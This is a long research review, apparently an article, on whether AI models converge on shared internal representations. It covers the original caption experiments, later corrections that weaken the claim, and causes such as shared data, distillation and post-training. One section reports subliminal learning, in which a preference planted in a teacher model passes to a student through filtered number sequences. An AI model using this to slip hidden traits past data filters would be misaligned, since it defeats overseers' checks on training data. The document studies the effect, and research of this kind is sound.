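Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the pictures to vision Transformers trained in five ways. They also measured how well each language model predicted ordinary web text. The better a language model predicted this text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models.

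The top score of 0.16 means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, 1.6 of their ten closest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 neighbours, so the overlap is far greater than unrelated models would produce, but most neighbours still differ. The true chance level is somewhat higher, because the researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best match. They also represented each caption by averaging over all its words, and found no strong similarity when they used only the last word. Later researchers have repeated the experiment with far more pictures and with corrections for chance, and have disputed how much of the trend remains.

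The models were also less independent than the difference between text and images suggests. People who can see wrote the text, often about what they saw. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, was the most similar to the language models. Every model in this comparison was a Transformer, so the experiment can't show whether a different architecture would have produced similar representations.

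CLIP became less similar to the language models after further training to sort images into a fixed set of categories, so specializing a model can apparently undo some of the convergence.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could make representations more alike.

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations will work as developers train models to do more tasks. A representation good enough for ten tasks must also be good enough for any five of them, so adding tasks can't increase the number of representations that work. Even predicting the next word counts as many tasks, because it can require grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of geography, depending on the sentence.

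Having fewer options doesn't guarantee that those left are similar. If the options are the numbers from 1 to 100 and a new task rules out everything except 1 and 100, the two left are as far apart as any pair could be. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether extra tasks make real networks more alike.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this by training small Transformers to answer questions about the locations of 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. The models were given only code numbers for the cities and the correct answers, not the coordinates. Among models with no tasks in common, those trained on two tasks each had much more similar representations than those trained on one, and their CKA similarity reached about 0.85 in most of the layers measured. A third task added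 little in those layers. Nearly all the single-task models were also accurate at their own tasks, so accuracy alone does not explain the greater similarity of the two-task models. However, all the models shared an architecture, and every task was a geometry problem about the same map.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a stronger result for networks that solve the same task. If the task is hard enough that both networks need all their parts, and their final layers match after a simple linear conversion, then under certain technical conditions their earlier layers must match too. Yamins and Nayebi point out that the Platonic hypothesis is about models with different tasks, where they expect much less similarity, and that the evidence for it is still mostly experimental.

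According to the capacity hypothesis, larger models are more likely to find the best representation. Two small models may both be unable to express it and learn different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. This argument holds only if there is one best representation and it is nearly the same for models trained with different objectives.

The last pressure is a preference for simplicity. Huh and colleagues argue that training steers networks towards simple solutions, and does so more strongly as they grow. This matters because a very large network can fit its training data in countless ways, which could otherwise make large models less alike. Part of the preference comes from techniques that developers add, such as penalties on large weights, and part seems to come from deep networks themselves.

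Ziyin and Chuang (2025) show in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that the training method can make networks' representations converge. They studied a simplified network whose layers only multiply and add. One layer of such a network could double a number and the next could halve it, which would change the representation but not the output. Because there are endless variations of this kind, almost all equally accurate solutions have different representations. Yet in their model the standard training method, which adjusts the network after each small random batch of data, favours solutions whose representations are identical apart from rotation and scale, even if the networks have different sizes and receive the data in different forms.

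Ziyin and Chuang attribute this striking convergence to the randomness of training, not to any of the causes others had proposed. The alternatives to the shared representation are just as accurate, so accuracy can't explain why networks converge on it. The similarity comes from using the same training method, so it is more like sharing an origin than arriving at the same best solution. A system that learned in some other way might be just as capable but represent things quite differently. The proof also fails if the network's remaining errors depend on the input, as they usually would in practice.

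### What the shared representation might be

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about where convergence would end. They imagine a world made of separate events, which a model observes through pictures, words or some other medium. The model receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. Researchers call this contrastive learning. The best possible model of this kind gives two observations, a and b, a similarity equal to a constant plus

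log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. If red and orange each make up 10% of observations, chance would put them together in 1% of pairs. If they in fact make up 4% of pairs, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. Things that occur together more often than chance predicts end up close together in the representation.

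If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures of a red event and an orange event will occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. A model trained on pictures and a model trained on words will then learn the same similarities, apart from a constant, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" illustrates its claim with an experiment on colour. The experiment counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours so that those often found together were close. The resulting arrangement resembles both how people perceive colours and how language models encode colour words. Colour is a favourable example because a few dimensions are enough to describe it.

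The argument makes strong assumptions. It requires enough data, successful training, a world regular enough for a network to represent these similarities exactly, and no loss of information in any medium. But many different photographs fit one caption, and people don't write about events in proportion to how often they occur. Newspapers, for example, report plane crashes and ignore uneventful flights. The language models in the caption experiment were not contrastive learners either, although Huh and colleagues cite research suggesting that models trained to predict text learn similar statistics. They present the argument as one possible account of the endpoint.

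### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

The final part of the paper lists several reasons why convergence might be incomplete, one of which is that some information exists in only one medium. A description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two models share limits how similar they can become. To test this, they used a language model to shorten detailed descriptions of images to various lengths, and the longer versions produced more similarity between language and vision models. The computer scientist Alexei Efros, a sceptic who has advised three of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most of what we encounter is harder to translate.

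Convergence may also be limited to some fields. Huh and colleagues note that robotics has no standard way of representing the world yet, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits how much data robots can collect. Their argument applies only to systems that must do many things well. A program that predicts protein shapes may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and each may do better with shortcuts that would be useless elsewhere. Huh and colleagues add that such shortcuts could become more important if energy or computing power runs short.

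Finally, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* accepts that the AI community itself may cause some of the similarity between models. Many researchers try to imitate human reasoning, which could push models towards humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Available equipment matters too. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, without being better than its rivals. If Transformers spread partly for this reason, some of their similarity reflects which designs suited the available chips.

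### Which pressures would affect future agents?

The pressure from many tasks is the most likely to affect agents unconnected to today's models, because it comes from what a system has to do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for agents that pursue goals with many steps. Such an agent's choices reveal how likely it thinks each action is to succeed, so anyone who could give it enough different goals could work out its model of the world. If an action works half the time, and the agent achieves goals of up to 101 steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would, the estimate of the action's success rate recovered from the agent's choices will be wrong by at most about 7 percentage points. For goals of up to 1,001 steps, the limit is about 2 points. The proof holds for any architecture or training method, but it assumes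 that the agent can observe everything relevant and that the rules of its world don't change. An agent whose goals all concern the very next step doesn't have to contain such a model.

Two agents could contain equally accurate models of the world and still store them in different ways. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that the internal states of two agents must correspond one to one if both approach perfect performance on the same tasks and neither draws any distinction that the tasks don't require. But states that are similar in one agent can correspond to states that are dissimilar in the other, so the agents might still score low on a test of shared neighbours. Agents with different tasks would need different distinctions, so competing agents that each specialized in one line of work might be under much less pressure to converge than general-purpose agents would.

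Greater capacity would make future agents more alike only if their tasks have a single best solution. The preference for simplicity would carry over to agents trained much like today's networks, but perhaps not to agents that learned differently. Similarity that comes from researchers' habits or the available chips could disappear when those change.

All these pressures act on how a system represents the world, and none of them selects its goals. The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that can pursue whatever goal it is given, so the proof applies equally to two agents with opposite goals.

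## Has the claim of converging representations held up?

Huh and colleagues based their claim largely on 1,024 captioned pictures and a score of how similarly vision and language models represented them, which rose as the language models improved. Later tests support a narrower claim. There is good evidence that the two kinds of model group things into similar broad categories, but little evidence that their representations match in finer detail. Researchers still dispute whether newer models continue the trend.

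### Why bigger models can look more alike

Gröger and colleagues showed that two features of large models can raise similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of values a model uses to represent each item. CKA compares two models' full tables of similarities between items, including each item's similarity to itself. If the values are random and very numerous, each item is about equally unlike every other, so the self-similarities dominate both tables and make them look much the same. If two models assigned purely random values to 1,024 items, their CKA score would average about 0.2 with 256 values per item and about 0.8 with 4,096.

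The other is depth, the number of layers. Like many researchers, Huh and colleagues reported the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144.

More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so these effects could create a trend towards similarity where none exists. To correct for them, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that chance results exceed only about 5% of the time, and calculated

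(score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

with negative results counted as 0. A score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures that compare whole representations also lost most of their trend. But the neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the model's width. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same pattern.

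The models' representations matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were. A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no similarity after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models can share neighbourhoods without having identical representations.

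### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, but in so small a collection, the nearest match for a photograph of a sports car may be a van because the collection contains nothing closer. Two models can then have the same nearest neighbours without representing cars similarly in any detail.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, including the sceptic Alexei Efros, tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as test cases but let the models find neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures. The score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from 0.058 to 0.001 when they counted only the single nearest neighbour.

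A score of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, since ten random picks from 15 million items would almost never match. But identical representations would agree no matter how many items there were. Pairs of models from the same modality scored much higher in the same test, between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection doesn't eliminate agreement in general. One of these pairs was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which have an obvious common origin. Another, DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, came from different developers.

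With more items to choose from, each model finds better neighbours by its own standard. For a photograph of a car, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. When Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% of items at every size (for example, 150,000 neighbours out of 15 million), the score stayed stable. The two models agree about broad groups, such as which pictures show vehicles, but mostly disagree about which vehicles are most alike. The neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis also covered about 1% of the items, so the hypothesis describes fairly coarse agreement.

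Captions may be part of the reason, because a language model can't match pictures by pose if the caption doesn't mention it. Koepke and colleagues therefore had an AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. As in the 2024 paper, longer descriptions increased similarity, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words.

Even then, the result depended on the measure. On CKA, which mostly reflects a few dominant differences between items, vision–language pairs reached 83% to 92% of the similarity between vision models. They reached only 51% to 58% on a stricter test, which compared how each model ranked all pairs of items from closest to furthest apart.

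One result is in some tension with the idea that models share categories but not details. When Koepke and colleagues compared rankings only within single categories, agreement for vision–language pairs reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision models, well above the figure for the whole collection. So some fine distinctions carry over from pictures to long descriptions. The near-total disagreement at 15 million items came from ordinary web captions, which are usually short.

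### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also tested a prediction that follows from the 2024 paper, that better language models will keep becoming more similar to vision models. They collected 55 language models, fitted a line to the results for the original ones, and checked whether newer models fell on it, using tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic. The newer models' similarity to DINOv2, a vision model, levelled off. The line's squared errors were 1.6 to 2.8 times as large as those from simply guessing the newer models' average.

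The trend did partly continue on two older tests, which are closer to the task of predicting text. But many recent models score near the maximum on such tests, which makes them less useful for measuring further progress. DINOv2 itself may also have set the limit. All four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result, but the study did not improve the vision and language models together.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the Wikipedia captions were too poor to show the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its similarity to DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pictures and 0.66 on a collection with careful, detailed captions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of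 the captions seems to matter more than their length. Similarity also correlated with scores on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with scores on school mathematics. This makes sense if the models share knowledge about what things are like, which helps little with arithmetic.

This reply does not fully answer the objection. The 21 models range from old and weak to recent and strong, so the correlation could come mostly from the difference between generations, even if similarity has stopped rising among the best models. Each comparison also used only 1,024 items, so it measured similarity only coarsely.

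Capability may not be the main influence on how similar representations become. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text model with 109 million weights to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same picture. Its similarity score with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. Training to predict the next word in the same descriptions needed 42 times as many examples to reach a given level of similarity.

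Balestriero and LeCun also prove that separately trained models of this kind will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. The proof assumes that the training pairs in every modality link the same scenes equally often, that each observation fully identifies its scene, and that training succeeds perfectly. Real captions don't fully identify their scenes. They argue that predicting the next word works less well because the start and end of a document share its style as well as its subject, so the model uses part of its representation to record the style.

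The small model had an advantage because its training text consisted entirely of picture descriptions, paired to show which ones belonged together. But it is far less capable than Qwen2.5-72B at almost everything else. A model's similarity to vision models therefore depends heavily on what it is trained to do, and a more capable agent with different training need not be more similar to them.

### Can the correction hide real convergence?

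Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the shuffling correction can remove a real trend in CKA, or even reverse one. The threshold depends on the layers that score highest by chance, which need not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.50 against a vision model and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model looks less similar to the vision model despite its higher raw score.

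Shi and colleagues found this effect in real models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score with vision models. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

| Language-model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
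| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that whether whole representations converge remains an open question.

Their results don't establish that such convergence exists. LLaMA and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and three models fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. The trends also depended on how the researchers prepared the data. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the trend across BLOOMZ models at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. Even for the neighbour score, which had survived the shuffling test, it went from 0.84 to −0.92.

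They also examined the fall in scores in larger collections. As a collection grows, each item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the test becomes more demanding for any pair of models. Each doubling of the collection lowered the neighbour score by about a third for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. A score due to chance alone would halve. These results agree with what Koepke and colleagues had measured, but a low score in a huge collection is partly due to the test being harder.

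### Links without distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis contrasts local similarity with global similarity. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the usual measures also differ in another way. The neighbour score depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. To separate these two differences, they used a global measure that ignores distances. It compares the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. Two models are similar on this measure if their trees contain the same links.

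Across the same 204 pairs of models, the trees generally became more alike as the models grew, even after the shuffling correction. You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, a link whose length differed by 10% counted for 39% of its full value, and the score fell to between 35% and 39% of its original level. At a stricter setting, such a link counted for almost nothing, and the score fell to about 6% of its original level. Stricter weighting inevitably lowers the scores, but it also weakened their increase with model size. They conclude that models are converging on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

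The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the new measure mostly repeats the old one. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than by chance, but there was no clear evidence that they matched better in larger models.

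Why would models share neighbours but not distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a model builds its representation of an item by adding up attributes:

representation = sum of (weight × direction) for each attribute + noise

A beagle might have the attributes "dog", "small" and "brown", and a spaniel might share two of these. Two models that recognize the same attributes will both place the beagle near the spaniel and far from a lorry. But if one model gives more weight to colour and the other to size, the exact distances will differ between them.

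To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a representation down into a few active features. These features were often more similar across vision and language models than the original representations were. They also compared language models with text-embedding models and found that the two kinds agreed more about common words than about rare ones. This fits their view that limited data adds noise, and it suggests that better models look more alike partly because they have usually seen more examples. But if models agree most about what their training data cover well, we should expect them to agree less about unfamiliar things.

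### Models that predict the results of actions

All of this evidence comes from models that encode pictures, video or text. An agent also has to predict what its actions will do, and a model that does this is called a world model. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models for five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope. Each combined a fixed vision model with a predictor, a new network that learned to forecast the vision model's next output. The researchers varied the vision model and measured whether the predictors became alike.

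In most of the tasks, predictors built on two quite different vision models, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to a reference predictor built on DINOv2. This similarity didn't just come from the vision models, since the predictors were usually less alike than those models early in training, and the similarity then often recovered as they learned to predict. In several cases, two predictors stitched together could still plan successfully.

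The predictor built on a ResNet stayed different throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but it was also much worse at most of the tasks. It succeeded 26% of the time at pushing an object into place, compared with 90% for the reference. The experiment doesn't show whether architecture or poor performance explains the difference. All the predictors also had the same design, training data and objective, so the study shows that learning to predict can make models more alike under favourable conditions, which competing developers would not necessarily provide.

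### Models that learn from the same kind of data

Models of the same modality are much more similar to each other than to models of a different modality. On the well-captioned pictures, Herbst and colleagues found neighbour scores just above 0.3 between vision and language models, compared with about 0.5 within a modality. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports an average of 0.56 across 406 pairs of language models.

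Even language models don't agree at every level of detail. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 of them ranked the distances between sentences. The correlation between models' rankings was about 0.53 across all pairs, but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs. Part of this drop may be statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when all the distances are similar. The result doesn't contradict the high neighbour scores, because two models can choose the same ten neighbours and rank them differently.

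Models can also be more similar at one stage of a computation than at another. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models 800 reasoning problems and split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA score was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that the models took in the problems in similar ways but produced their answers differently. However, the researchers did not apply the shuffling correction, and in one check untrained networks scored 0.864 with each other while trained ones scored 0.612. A high CKA score between language models, such as the 0.875 here, may therefore reflect their shared architecture more than anything they have learned.

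### What has survived

| Level of detail | Models of different modalities | Models of one modality |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | Clear agreement, even among millions of items | Clear agreement |
| Closest neighbours among millions of items | Almost none with ordinary captions | Substantial, but far from complete |
| Distances | Weak agreement; no settled evidence of convergence | Moderate overall among language models, weak among similar sentences |
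| Rise with capability | Clear for the models of 2024; disputed for newer ones | Found among vision models in 2024 |

Representations agree most between models of the same modality, which are also the most likely to share data and architectures. Agreement between image and text models is better evidence of a common optimum, but it is mostly coarse, and even that might be explained by shared training data.

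Similarity would not by itself show that the models had found the structure of reality, either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't show whether the state represents dogs or things that look like dogs. Two models could share such a state, including its response to the horse. To find out what the state represents, researchers would have to study how each model uses it, which similarity scores don't measure.

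## Are models alike because of common origins or because one solution is best?

Similarity scores can't show why two models are alike. To find out, researchers have to change one possible cause while keeping the others fixed, and outsiders can't do this with the leading commercial models. Each company tends to change its data, architecture and training methods together between releases, and discloses little about them. Most of the evidence about causes therefore comes from small models trained for the purpose, from open-weight models, and from comparisons between systems that have unusually little in common.

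### Overlapping training data

Two models that learn from the same text can pick up the same facts, phrases and mistakes. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. These models come from five companies.

The researchers measured the effect of such overlap by training pairs of small models and varying the share of training examples that both models saw, from none to all. The two models in a pair always had the same architecture, task and amount of data. In image classifiers and small language models, CKA scores rose steadily with the overlap, both on inputs like the training data and on unfamiliar ones. The trend was less regular in a small image-generating network.

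The experiment may understate how much shared sources matter. Even when two models had no training examples in common, their data came from the same collection of photographs or the same body of text, so any remaining similarity may still have come from that shared source. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and we can't infer from the results how much of the similarity between, say, GPT and Llama comes from Common Crawl.

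### Learning from other developers' models

Training a new model on another model's output, known as distillation, is usually cheaper than paying people to write the training answers. Some developers do it openly. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained one of Meta's small Llama models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1, so the result derives from two companies' models. Developers can also do this by accident, when a chatbot's answers end up on web pages that they later collect as training data.

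Distillation can narrow the range of a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages of post-training. Think lost its variety in the first stage, when it learned to imitate sample answers. The study attributes this to learning from just two teacher models with related histories, and recommends that developers who value variety use several teachers with different training. If competing developers all rely on the same few teachers, their models may end up with the same narrow range of answers.

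It is much harder to say how often developers copy their rivals' models. A developer that copies a competitor's closed model may be breaking the competitor's terms of use and has little reason to announce it. Close agreement on wrong answers, like that between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, can raise suspicion but can't show whether one model learned from the other or both came from the same source.

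### Traits that pass through unrelated data

One group of experiments shows that copying can pass on traits nobody intended to copy. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before this training.

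Cloud and colleagues found that the preference mostly passed between models with the same base. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast, using a million number sequences from a Qwen model instructed to love cats. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap.

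Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked out which parts of a shared base matter. They used versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differed in starting weights (the random numbers a model has before training), pretraining data order, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the median gain in those cases.

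| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared base therefore makes the effect far stronger but isn't necessary for it. The starting weights are random and contain no information about the world, so if sharing them helps a trait pass between two models, the models must still carry a trace of their common starting point after pretraining.

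A shared base seems to matter less when the student learns from more than the teacher's text. Tang and colleagues also had students write ordinary passages and then trained them to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the main comparison students with the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. This is partly because a teacher that favours bears also gives bear-related words higher probabilities, even in passages that mention no animals. A company copying a rival's closed model usually sees only its text, but that may be enough, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other research in which preferences passed between model families through natural language.

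Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest with medium-sized adapters, disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights, and usually faded when the student's opening instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model. However, their strongest results between different models often came after so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

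The effect is fragile, but it is still useful evidence about convergence. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the gap between models by proposing that a preference corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal representation, and that parts of this direction are specific to each model. If Qwen and Llama had reached the same internal solution, a student of either kind should have learned the preference from the numbers about equally well. The two may still represent broad categories similarly, but they clearly differ in details that models with a common origin share.

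### Post-training and people's preferences

Many developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people tend to favour answers that a pretrained model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias. Companies that never exchange data could therefore push their models towards the same conventional answers.

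Post-training that makes each of two models more repetitive makes them more alike only if both come to favor the same answers. Suppose two pretrained models are asked to name a tree, and each outputs "oak" 40% of the time and "maple" and "pine" 30% each. Their answers will match 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). If post-training raises "oak" to 80% in both models and lowers the other two to 10% each, they will match 66% of the time. If it raises "oak" to 80% in one model and "maple" to 80% in the other, they will match only 17% of the time. Something other than repetitiveness, such as similar web text, has to explain why models favor the same answers.

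Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training mostly address the first step, whether a model becomes more repetitive. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that learning from sample answers preserved variety while training on preferences reduced it. Afterwards, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test, all the answers had essentially the same meaning. Think instead lost its variety while learning from sample answers, whereas Instruct kept some through that stage and lost it during preference training, so the data a developer uses affects when the narrowing happens. Learning from sample answers does not always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it could bring a model's variety closer to that of the samples, whether the model started out more or less varied than they were.

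*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on how well they predict people's behaviour. The pretrained models did better in almost every direct comparison, and the gap grew across generations of Qwen. This is good evidence that post-training makes models less like people, but it doesn't show that models from different companies become more alike.

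Post-training can also spread a specific habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI-written stories, with lighthouses and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in a single open model's post-training data. Any developer who used those stories could have ended up with the same character. By contrast, a general preference for familiar answers could appear in models from companies that share no data, but only if those companies train their models to please people with similar tastes.

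### Architecture and training methods

Sharing an architecture has only a modest effect on whether two models make the same mistakes. The most useful comparison of internal representations comes from scientific models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) examined 59 models, most of them built to predict the properties of molecules, materials or proteins. Some of the architectures had been trained on more than one dataset, which made it possible to compare the influence of architecture with that of data.

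On materials like those in the training data, the choice of training data affected how similar models were more than architecture did. Models with the eSEN architecture were more similar to models with a different architecture trained on the same dataset than to eSEN models trained on a different one. On large molecules unlike anything in most models' training data, the pattern reversed and models grouped by architecture. Nearly all of them made poor predictions about these molecules, yet their representations contained much the same information. Models with similar designs may therefore agree most on problems they understand poorly, which makes their agreement on unfamiliar problems poor evidence that they have found the right answer.

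The training method can matter even when the finished systems behave identically. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull, one evolved and one trained conventionally. They rewrote the evolved network in the layered form of an ordinary one without changing what it computed, and the two still differed internally. When the researchers gradually changed individual weights, the evolved network was much better at varying a meaningful feature of the picture. Two systems that score the same on every test may therefore respond very differently to further training or alteration. Nearly all large models learn by some version of the conventional method, which may explain some of their similarity.

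### Pressure from the task

If models become alike because a task has a best solution, giving two models more similar tasks should make them more alike even when nothing else changes. Li and colleagues tested this with pictures that each had a shape, a digit and a colour. Both models in a pair saw the same pictures, and only the labels differed. In one version, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In another, one learned shape and digit while the other learned shape and colour, so half of the task was shared. In the last, both learned all three. CKA scores rose as the tasks overlapped more.

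Li and colleagues also measured how informative the degree of overlap was about the similarity score. The result was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. The figure for tasks comes from one kind of classifier and one simple image dataset, while the others average over several kinds of model, so these results don't establish that tasks matter more than data. The models in each pair also shared an architecture, so the experiment can't show that systems with different designs would arrive at the same solution.

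Models seem to agree more on some inputs than on others. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, selected the Wikipedia pictures that four vision models represented most similarly. On these pictures, similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high as on a random selection. The four vision models had different training objectives, which suggests that the agreement depends partly on the pictures. But all four were vision Transformers, and the pictures may show common subjects that both photographs and web text cover well.

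### Translating between models without paired examples

The most striking evidence of shared structure in language models comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Converting one model's embeddings into another's normally requires examples of the same text in both. Jha and colleagues built a translator without any such examples. They used embeddings of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other, with no information about how the two sets corresponded.

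Their system, vec2vec, converts embeddings from either model into a shared format and then into the other model's format. During training, a second network learns to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator improves until the two are hard to distinguish. Training also requires that an embedding end up close to where it started after translation to the other format and back, and that translation preserve the similarities between passages. The method is somewhat like lining up two unlabelled maps of the same country by the shape of the coast.

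The researchers then translated passages that were new to the system and checked whether each result was closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates. The table shows the share of correct matches for different kinds of pair.

| Pair of models | With no translation | With vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Both built on BERT | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Built on different language models | About 0% | 82–100% |
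| A text model and CLIP | Not possible | 0–72% |

The models built on BERT needed no translation. Their embeddings remained compatible after further training because the models had inherited the same internal coordinates. Models built on different base models had incompatible coordinates, but their overall arrangement of passages was similar enough for vec2vec to match them. Common origins, in the sense of a shared pretrained model, can't explain this second result.

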